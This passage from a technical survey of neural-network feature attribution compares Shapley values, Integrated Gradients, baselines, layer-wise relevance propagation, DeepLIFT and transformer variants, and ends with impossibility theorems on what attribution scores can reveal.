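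The uniqueness theorem for SHAP has the same limit. Lundberg and Lee consider all methods, including LIME, that explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each present feature. They prove that, among these, only Shapley values satisfy completeness (which they call local accuracy) and consistency and give missing features a score of zero. But the theorem assumes "a given simplified input mapping", so someone must first decide what the model receives when a feature is absent.

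The original claim for Integrated Gradients had two steps, and both needed correction. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the straight path. In the first step, Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem about cost sharing to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so the theorem does not apply, and the claim is false.

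Their repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. ReLU networks need an extra technical condition. Integrated Gradients is one such method, with a single straight path from baseline to input. Shapley values are another, with d! paths along the edges of the box between those two points. The axioms they share therefore give no basis for choosing between them.

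The second step was the claim that the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found other such paths in 2021. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude these paths by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The straight line is then the only remaining single path without reversals.

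The same paper proves three other characterisations, one of them based on products of powers. The function x1¹⁰⁰·x2 equals 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). With a baseline of zero, Shapley values give each feature half of this total, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x1, which enters the product 100 times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, but they also think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and expect other contexts to require properties that Integrated Gradients lacks.

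### Choosing the baseline

Both methods explain the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. If the small network's baseline is (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), only x1 differs from the input, and both methods give (1, 0). The Integrated Gradients score for x1 changes from −1 to 1, even though the network and the input are the same. The first score measures the effect of x1 as both pixels brighten from black, whereas the second measures its effect as the left pixel brightens while the right pixel is already lit.

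Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero, so that the shares describe the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but an explanation relative to that image would contain traces of the microscope. For images, they use a black baseline.

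A black baseline has the same problem as gradient times input, since black pixels always score zero. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, using blurred or noisy images as baselines, and averaging over baselines taken from the training images. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. They cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero baseline and an average-image baseline gave most features scores of opposite sign.

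For text, the usual baseline replaces each token's list of numbers with zeros, although no real token is represented this way. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a list of zeros would represent a word with no importance.

Sarpong and Commey object when researchers fail to report the baseline or present scores that depend on one as the only possible answer. They do not regard the dependence itself as a defect.

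### Correlated features

Instead of a single baseline, one can fill in absent features with values from real data. There are two ways to do so, and they differ when features are correlated. The interventional method draws the absent values without regard to the present ones. The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the present ones:

```
interventional:  v(S) = average of f, with S at its actual values and the rest drawn freely from the data
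conditional:     v(S) = average of f over cases in the data whose values for S match the input
```

Suppose a model's output is x1, and x2 is a duplicate of x1 in the data. Half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values must sum to 0.5. If only x2 is present, the interventional average is still 0.5, because the output doesn't depend on x2. The conditional average is 1, because every case with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1. The interventional Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0), and the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25).

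Conditional Shapley values can therefore credit a feature that the model never uses. In the COMPAS dispute described earlier, they could give race a share of a risk score that the tool computed from age and criminal history alone. Interventional values avoid this, but they require the model's output for inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. A trained network's output for such inputs may be arbitrary.

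Sarpong and Commey report that researchers remain divided. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones for risk management because interventional values rely on unrealistic inputs. The interventional version seems the better default for understanding what the model computes, since it gives zero to features the model doesn't use. Conditional values are better suited to measuring how informative each feature is about the prediction in the population.

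SHAP contributed to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee define its values through conditional averages but assume that features are independent when calculating them, so the computed values are interventional. Sarpong and Commey count four versions of "Shapley values" in the literature and ask researchers to state which one they computed.

### Computing the scores

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every possible set of present features. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features. One can instead average over randomly sampled orders, but for such an image a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

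Kernel SHAP reduces the number of runs by using the same kind of linear fit as LIME. Lundberg and Lee show that the coefficients of the fit are exactly the Shapley values if each set of s present features, out of d, gets this weight:

```
weight(s) = (d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) · s · (d − s) ]
```

The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must match the output at the baseline and at the input. For the small network, the coefficients must therefore sum to 5. With that constraint, the coefficients that best fit the other two outputs, −1 and 4, are (0, 5). The equally weighted LIME fit in the previous section had the same coefficients but predicted 4.5 for the original input instead of 5. With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five, whereas LIME gives high weights only to sets close to the original input. Practical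 versions of Kernel SHAP sample the sets, so their scores are estimates.

Integrated Gradients takes much less computation than Shapley values. An average of gradients at evenly spaced points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the exact value. A translation network required 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should sum to the difference in output, so a sum that doesn't match shows that there are too few points.

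The name GradientSHAP can be misleading, because the method averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. If (0, 0) were the only baseline, it would return (−1, 6) for the small network rather than the Shapley values.

### What the axioms leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment for evaluating attribution methods. In every test they considered, a surprising result could come from the attribution method, the network or the test's damage to the input. An axiom can rule out some of a method's errors for every network, even when the correct scores are unknown.

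Their paper also describes how the scores exposed a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

The objection is that the axioms constrain how scores are calculated without establishing what a score means. Wang and colleagues consider the axioms necessary and desirable but warn that they may not be sufficient for a meaningful explanation. In the small network, for example, x1 has a Shapley value of 0 even though it affects the output in both orders, because its effects of −1 and 1 cancel. A reader may well infer from the zero that x1 was unused, since the dummy axiom guarantees that an unused feature gets zero.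 Completeness also helps little with individual scores, since it does not even settle whether x1 counted against the output. Sarpong and Commey also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can combine completeness and linearity with a certain standard of faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This seems to give the axioms too much weight, because few people have a view on non-decreasing positivity, while many have a definite question about a model. It is easier to start from what each method computes. The −1 from Integrated Gradients means that, as both pixels brighten together from black to their actual values, the brightening of x1 lowers the output by 1 in total. The Shapley value of 0 means that switching on x1 leaves the output unchanged on average, if x2 is equally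 likely to be on or off. Someone who wants to know what happens if the left pixel goes dark in this image needs only the removal effect, which is a fall of 1 in the output.

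## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits a network's output logit among the units of the last hidden layer, then splits each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on down to the input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published the method in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. The user chooses a splitting rule for each layer instead of a baseline, and that choice can change the scores as much as a new baseline changes Shapley values.

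### The basic rule

Suppose unit j computes a weighted sum z_j of the activations in the layer below. Unit i, with activation a_i and weight w_ij, adds z_ij = a_i·w_ij to that sum. The basic rule gives unit i the same fraction of unit j's relevance R_j:

```
R_i = Σ over j of (z_ij / z_j) · R_j
```

Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. Without biases, the fractions for each unit j sum to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output. This property, called conservation, guarantees completeness at the input, relative to an output of zero.

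In the small network at x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the output of 5 is the sum of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2:

```
from the output (5):   h1 gets  6/5 · 5 = 6         h2 gets −1/5 · 5 = −1
from h1 (6):           x1 gets  1/3 · 6 = 2         x2 gets  2/3 · 6 = 4
from h2 (−1):          x1 gets  3/1 · (−1) = −3     x2 gets −2/1 · (−1) = 2
total:                 x1 = −1                      x2 = 6
```

A fraction can be negative or larger than 1. The sum inside h2 is 3 − 2 = 1, so x1 has a fraction of 3 and x2 a fraction of −2. The calculation combines the two routes from x1 only in the last line, so one can follow the relevance of a single hidden unit down to the input.

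The result, (−1, 6), is the same as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that every unit in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient. This is true of the output, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. If a unit is switched on, its activation equals z_j, so R_j / z_j is its gradient. If it is switched off, its relevance and gradient are both zero. The basic rule then becomes a_i times the sum of w_ij · gradient_j. Backpropagation uses the same sum to find the gradient of unit i, so the relation also holds one layer down and, layer by layer, at the input.

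The match with gradient times input survives biases if z_j includes them, but conservation among the features does not. A bias is one of the terms in z_j, so it takes a share of the relevance and has nowhere to pass it. The saturation example, min(1, x1 + x2), is a network with one hidden unit and two biases:

```
1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
```

At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from the output bias, which absorbs all the relevance, so both features get zero. At (0.2, 0.3), below the cap, the output bias takes 1 and the hidden bias takes −1. These cancel, and the features get 0.2 and 0.3. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest checking LRP software by setting all biases to zero, since the scores should then sum to the logit.

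### Why different layers get different rules

If LRP consisted only of the basic rule, it would add little to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Two modified rules are common:

```
epsilon:  R_i = Σ over j of  z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j
gamma:    R_i = Σ over j of  a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / [Σ over k of a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺)] · R_j
```

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the magnitude of the denominator, which prevents division by a number close to zero. The constant absorbs some relevance, proportionally more from units whose inputs nearly cancel. In the gamma rule, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so γ boosts the positive weights. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only rule, which divides a unit's relevance only among its positive contributions.

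The small network shows how much the choice matters. The constants here are large to make the effect visible, and the output layer uses the basic rule except in the last row:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1, in the hidden layer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1, in the hidden layer | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Positive-only in the hidden layer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Positive-only in both layers | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

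Four of the five rows satisfy conservation, but x1 counts against the output in one of those four and in favour of it in the other three.

Positive contributions are boosted because the basic rule amplifies relevance wherever contributions cancel. For example, it split the −1 at h2 into −3 and 2. Over dozens of layers, these large opposite values can make a heatmap noisy. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule works well for language models, while other rules work better for the convolutional layers of image models. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) used γ = 130 for the convolutional layer of one image model, which makes the rule almost positive-only, and γ = 0.001 for its linear layers, which makes it almost the basic rule.

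The positive-only rule can credit a feature that has no effect. For non-negative inputs, the network ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) always outputs x1. At (1, 2), its hidden units are 3 and 2 and its output is 1. The rule assigns all the relevance to the first hidden unit, then divides it into 1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2. In a network that computed x1 directly, x1 would get all the relevance. The rule therefore violates both the dummy axiom and implementation invariance on these inputs.

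### Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, is usually proposed as the single principle behind the rules, which would make them look less arbitrary. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the rate of change there times the input's distance from that point. Deep Taylor decomposition expands each unit separately around a root point, where the unit's output is zero, so only the input terms remain. These terms determine each input's share of the unit's relevance. Lee and Millan Arias derive the epsilon rule this way. For a weighted sum with its root point at zero, the terms are the contributions a_i·w_ij, and adding a stabilising constant completes the formula.

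The theory has critics, among them Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, and one weakness is already visible in h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2). At (1, 2) its value is 1, and it reaches zero at every point on the line 3·x1 = x2. Taking the rates from the side where the unit is on, three of these root points give:

| Root point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
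| (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| (2/3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the basic rule and the second is the positive-only rule. The third credits x2 for being 2 instead of 3. Any two numbers that sum to 1 correspond to some root point on this line. The theory can justify a rule only if there is a reason to prefer its root point, which is in effect a baseline for that one unit. LRP users therefore still choose a baseline, and they do so many times, usually without noticing.

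The derivation also assumes that a unit's relevance is proportional to its output. Under the basic rule, this holds exactly for h1, whose relevance is always 2·h1, but under other rules the factor can vary with the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the first-order approximation can introduce errors when activations interact nonlinearly.

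### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is related to LRP but uses an explicit baseline. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues presented it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). The user picks a reference input, and DeepLIFT passes back the differences between the activations for the input being explained and those for the reference. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its weighted sum.

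This solves the saturation problem. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the hidden unit of 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) falls from 1 to −1 as the input moves to (1, 1), while the unit's activation falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in activation to the change in the sum is therefore 1/2. Each feature lowers the sum by 1, so it lowers the activation by 0.5 and raises the output by 0.5. The scores satisfy completeness because the biases are the same for both inputs and cancel in the differences.

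DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, groups a unit's positive contributions together and its negative contributions together, then averages what each group adds over the two possible orders of adding them. In h2, each group contains a single feature, so this is the same as the Shapley calculation. The scores for the small network therefore equal its Shapley values, (0, 5), whereas the Rescale rule gives (−1, 6). With more features per group, the scores generally only approximate Shapley values. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, an extension that averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference inputs to approximate Shapley values.

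### Transformers multiply one activation by another

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token take in information from other tokens. For every pair of tokens, an attention layer multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other to get a score. Softmax turns one token's scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's "value" vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. Queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the layer multiplies activations by other activations, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights.

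Gradient times input does not conserve relevance in such a product. If y = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, the gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b, so each factor scores 6 and the total is 12, twice the output. Conservation also fails in a transformer's normalisation layers, which in the standard version subtract a vector's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Scaling the vector up or down leaves the result unchanged, so the scores of its entries sum to zero. Ameen Ali and colleagues analysed such failures in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) and found that they can be severe.

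By then, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already applied LRP to transformers. It used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, without propagating relevance back to the input tokens. Ali and colleagues' remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. In the product a·b, if a is an attention weight and b a value, b receives the full relevance of 6. The rest of the layer is then an ordinary weighted sum.

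Reduan Achtibat and colleagues objected that this ignores how the attention weights were computed. A token can matter because it changes those weights. If the word "not" affected a prediction only by increasing attention to the word after it, CP-LRP would give "not" no relevance. Their method, AttnLRP (2024), splits a product's relevance equally, so a and b would get 3 each. It propagates the attention weight's half back through softmax using gradient times input, then splits the result equally between query and key.

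Arras et al. point out that the softmax step does not conserve relevance, since softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero and so behaves partly like a bias. You et al. object that the step relies on the slope of softmax at the current scores. When the scores are large but similar, this slope may be a poor guide to what happens if a token is removed and its attention weight goes to the others.

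Both versions are easy to run. Arras and colleagues prove that ordinary backpropagation followed by gradient times input gives the LRP scores, provided the program first marks the right quantities as constants. For AttnLRP, this method was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### The same product in two groupings

Splitting a product equally seems neutral, but it depends on the order in which the network multiplies. You and colleagues show this with x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1·x2, which passes 6 to each of its factors. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), x1 gets the 12:

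| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Removal effect, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Setting any factor to zero makes the output zero, so the three removal effects are equal. They sum to 72, so no method that obeys conservation could reproduce them, but such a method could still give the three factors equal relevance. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give 8 to each.

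To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two versions of a small attention network without softmax. The versions shared their weights, differed only in the order of multiplication, and classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the removal effects. Integrated Gradients passed the invariance test, giving identical scores for both versions, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so it did not predict them well either.

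The experiment shows that, under equal splitting, relevance scores depend on how a programmer arranged the multiplication as well as on what the network computes. It does not show that AttnLRP's scores for real language models are as arbitrary, because standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping.

### CP-LRP against AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove features in order of their scores and track the model's output. Three later studies had more mixed results.

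You et al. compared both methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to classify film reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They measured how well the scores correlated with the effect of removing each token. They also ran a deletion test, which measures the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

Arras and colleagues tested explanations on subject-verb agreement instead. In a sentence such as "the keys to the cabinet are", the subject "keys" determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They started with about 29,000 real sentences and kept those where the model predicted the correct verb form. For each, they explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural forms, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

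*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read the activity of a cell's genes. Two of these, based on the language models Pythia and Gemma 2, receive a cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most active gene. A third, scGPT, receives gene names with their activity levels. The researchers explained the models' predictions of cell type and scored the explanations with a deletion test like that of You and colleagues.

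Higher numbers are better in every row, but they are comparable only within a row:

| Study and measure | Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, correlation with removal | BERT, SST | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| | BERT, IMDB | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| You and colleagues, deletion gap | BERT, SST | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | BERT, IMDB | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| Arras and colleagues, subject in top two | BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
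| | GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, deletion gap | Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| | scGPT (blood cells) | 4.948 | 5.140 |

Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP performs better throughout. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion, but their results support this only for SST. CP-LRP is also clearly better at matching removal effects only on SST. When they held the attention weights constant in only some layers, the match improved most in the middle and later layers, which fits their suspicion that the softmax step is at fault.

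Their data also give reason for caution about using single removals as the standard. On IMDB, ranking tokens by the actual effect of removing each one alone produced a deletion gap of only 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. The effect of removing a single token is evidently a poor guide to what happens when many are removed, as Ancona and colleagues had found with images.

The grammar test avoids damaging the input, but it assumes the model relies on the grammatical subject. A model could get the verb right from some other cue, and an accurate explanation would then score badly. The differences between model families are still hard to dismiss, because the two methods rank in the same order on the larger BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models as on the smaller ones. Arras and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 differed from the others. A third method, ALTI-Logit, which also divides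 the logit among tokens, did best on GPT-2, scoring 0.867 on the small model.

The evidence that either method improves on gradient times input is much stronger. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input put the subject in the top two 26% of the time, slightly less often than random scores did. On the Pythia and Gemma cell models, its deletion gap was negative, meaning that removing the genes it scored as least relevant hurt the prediction more than removing those it scored as most relevant.

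Because the results were mixed, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the combination of rules with the best deletion score for each model. This is sensible, but a deletion test used to select the rules can't also provide independent evidence that they are right. The choice of rules may sometimes make little difference. When the researchers replaced AttnLRP with the fixed-attention rule in one component of a model that predicts how cells respond to changes in their genes, the rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two kinds of score.

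### Position, and rules for every operation

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) identifies another place where relevance is lost. A transformer needs information about word order, and some models supply it by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the input. The relevance of the sum should then be divided between the token and the position. If one component of the sum gets 3 from the token and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 4, the position should receive a relevance of 1. Scores for the token part alone omit that amount, so they violate conservation.

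The PA-LRP method treats each input as a pair of a token and a position. Many newer models supply position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. In these models, PA-LRP also collects relevance at the rotations. For Llama 2 7B trained on IMDB, it reduced the error in one masking test by 14.5% compared with AttnLRP. For the smaller TinyLlama, the reduction was 39%, and using only the relevance from position reduced the error by 51%. The gains were much smaller for ordinary next-word prediction, where one accuracy measure rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. PA-LRP also adds up only the positive parts of the final scores, so it does not conserve relevance, even though conservation was the motivation for the method.

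LRP software usually needs new rules for each kind of layer, so each new architecture requires more work. Lee and Millan Arias address this with DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to the basic operations that make up every layer, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training networks already records these operations for backpropagation, but it doesn't always keep the numbers that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b with respect to each term is 1 whatever their values, so the record may omit a and b. DynamicLRP waits to split the relevance between a and b until it has recovered their values from elsewhere in the record.

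Lee and Millan Arias's method has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for images, sound and text. In a deletion test on an image transformer, it and AttnLRP's own software both had a gap of 1.46. Lee and Millan Arias followed AttnLRP's settings for image models in that test but skipped the softmax step, so the result does not support sending relevance through softmax.

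Coverage of 99.9% means that the software can produce scores for almost any network, but it doesn't measure whether the scores are right. Rules for single operations may make the grouping problem more common, since two programmers can build the same layer from different operations. You et al. suggest instead merging larger parts of an attention layer into one block with a single rule. This would leave fewer internal steps whose arrangement could affect the scores, but they did not develop such a rule.

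## What a relevance score does not let one infer

People usually want a relevance score to help them learn something else. A customer who was refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis would change if the scanner's brightness setting were slightly different. Both questions are about how the model behaves on inputs close to the actual one. A relevance score helps only if it lets the user answer such questions more reliably than by guessing.

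Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024) that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can fail this test completely.

### The premises

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both do. With several baseline points, completeness refers to the average output over them. Linearity makes it possible to treat features separately. If a model adds up functions that each depend on a single feature, both methods give feature j this score:

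```
score_j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j over the baseline
```

The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline's weight lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true in practice. A black image is far from any photograph, and the average bank customer may earn much more or less than the one who was refused.

The last premise is that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions. In such a class, a function's shape near the input does not limit its values further away. ReLU networks satisfy this premise because they compute piecewise linear functions.

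### Same score, opposite slopes

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. The formula above uses only the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline. Changing the function far from the input can therefore give the score any value without affecting how the model behaves near the input.

The small network already provides half of an example. With x2 held at 2 and a baseline of 0 for x1, x1 gets a score of 1, yet the output falls as x1 rises past 1. Here it is next to two other functions:

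| Function of x1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with x2 = 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 + x1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight from 7 at x1 = 0 to 4.9 at x1 = 0.9, then rising at a rate of 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same score but opposite slopes. The last two are identical from 0.9 upwards, but their scores have opposite signs. A user who sees only a score of 1 can't tell whether raising x1 a little would raise or lower the output.

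To make the comparison with guessing exact, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls near the input, and follows some rule that turns a score into the answer "rising" or "falling". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rising" for a rising model, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "falling" for a falling one. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in the class. ("Sensitivity" has its statistical meaning here and has nothing to do with the gradient.) The theorem states that, for every possible rule:

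```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

A rising model and a falling model can have the same score, and a rule based on the score must then answer "rising" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The two therefore sum to at most 1. Guessing already reaches this limit, since someone who ignores the score and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

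The same argument applies to whether a feature matters at all near the input, as one might ask if one suspected the feature of being spurious. In the saturation example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), both methods give each feature 0.5, although small changes to either feature do not change the output. In the small network, x1 has a Shapley value of 0, but small changes to it do change the output.

These scores correctly describe the whole change from the baseline to the input. Reading them as the effects of small changes near the input is a mistake.

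### Whether the failure is typical

The theorem is a worst-case result. Its proof uses functions chosen to bend exactly where the argument requires, and trained networks may rarely look like that. A rule could give the right answer for 99% of the networks people train and still have a sensitivity and specificity that sum to no more than 1, because one misleading pair of models is enough to impose that limit.

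Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result, for functions of the form a·xⁿ − x. Take n = 2, with x = 1 as the input and two equally likely baseline points, √0.75 and −√0.75:

```
output at the input      a − 1
average over baseline    0.75a           (the two −x terms cancel)
score                    0.25a − 1
slope at the input       2a − 1
```

The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above 4. Between these values, x gets a negative score even though a small increase in x raises the output. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens in about 31% of draws, even though the function is an ordinary parabola.

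In the other 69% the signs agree, but only because the score is negative in all but about 3 draws in 100,000 and most of these parabolas slope downwards at 1. Always guessing "falling" without looking at the score would do equally well.

Since a = 4·(score + 1), the slope equals 8·score + 7, and anyone who knew that the model belonged to this family could calculate the slope exactly from the score. The example therefore shows that a common reading of the sign can fail often, but not that the score contains no information about the slope. That information disappears only when the class of possible models is rich enough that many different slopes are compatible with one score. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network, so users are left with the sign and rough size of the score.

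Bilodeau and colleagues provide more direct evidence from trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user must infer from the score how changing a feature would change the output, which is what the loan applicant wants to know. In the spurious-feature task, the user must infer whether the model depends on the feature near the input. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how much specificity a rule loses as its sensitivity increases. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often lay close to it. The paper does not summarize the curves as single numbers. Its results are good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary networks, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

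### What remains possible

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they don't satisfy completeness. For a small enough change, a nonzero gradient gives the right direction, but it does not show how small the change must be. For example, at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 the slope is −1, but it changes to 2 once x1 falls to 2/3.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion using a different definition. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Learning the slope at one point excludes many functions, but those that remain can still behave in almost any way elsewhere. The two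 results seem compatible, because the earlier one concerns a tiny neighbourhood of a single input and this one concerns the whole function.

This limit also does not apply to linear models, because they are not a rich class. Each score is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so dividing by that difference gives the weight, which is the model's slope for that feature at every input.

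Even then, the weight describes the model and may be a poor guide to the data. Suppose a camera measures an object's brightness plus the light from a lamp (x1), and a second sensor measures the lamp alone (x2). The best estimate of the object's brightness is x1 − x2. If the object's brightness is 2 and the lamp adds 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and with a baseline of zero the scores are 5 and −3. The lamp has no statistical relation to the object's brightness, but it gets a large score because the model uses x2 to remove the lamp's light from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. These scores are appropriate for finding out what the model uses, but they mislead a researcher who takes a large score as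 a sign that the feature is related to the thing being predicted.

The most reliable way to find out how a change in the input affects the output is to run the model on the changed input. In the small network, raising x1 slightly to 1.1 gives an output of 4.9 instead of 5, so that increase lowers it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the user has stated exactly what they want to know. They prove a guarantee for it that requires about 20,000 evaluations for a model with 10 features. That takes little computation for a small model of loan applications but a lot for a large language model and a long text. Any finite number of evaluations can also miss a narrow region where the model behaves differently.

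One can also avoid the baseline premise by using the alternative the user has in mind as the baseline. If the input and this baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's score equals its removal effect, which is the exact answer to the user's question.

### Retrained models and correlated features

A ranking of features for one trained model may also not hold for another. In the earlier example, x2 duplicates x1 in the data, so the models 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 give identical outputs for every case. With the data as the baseline, their interventional Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). Each ranking is correct for its own model, and both models fit the data equally well.

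Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, generalize this, claiming that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (correlated with one another). A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores sum to the output.

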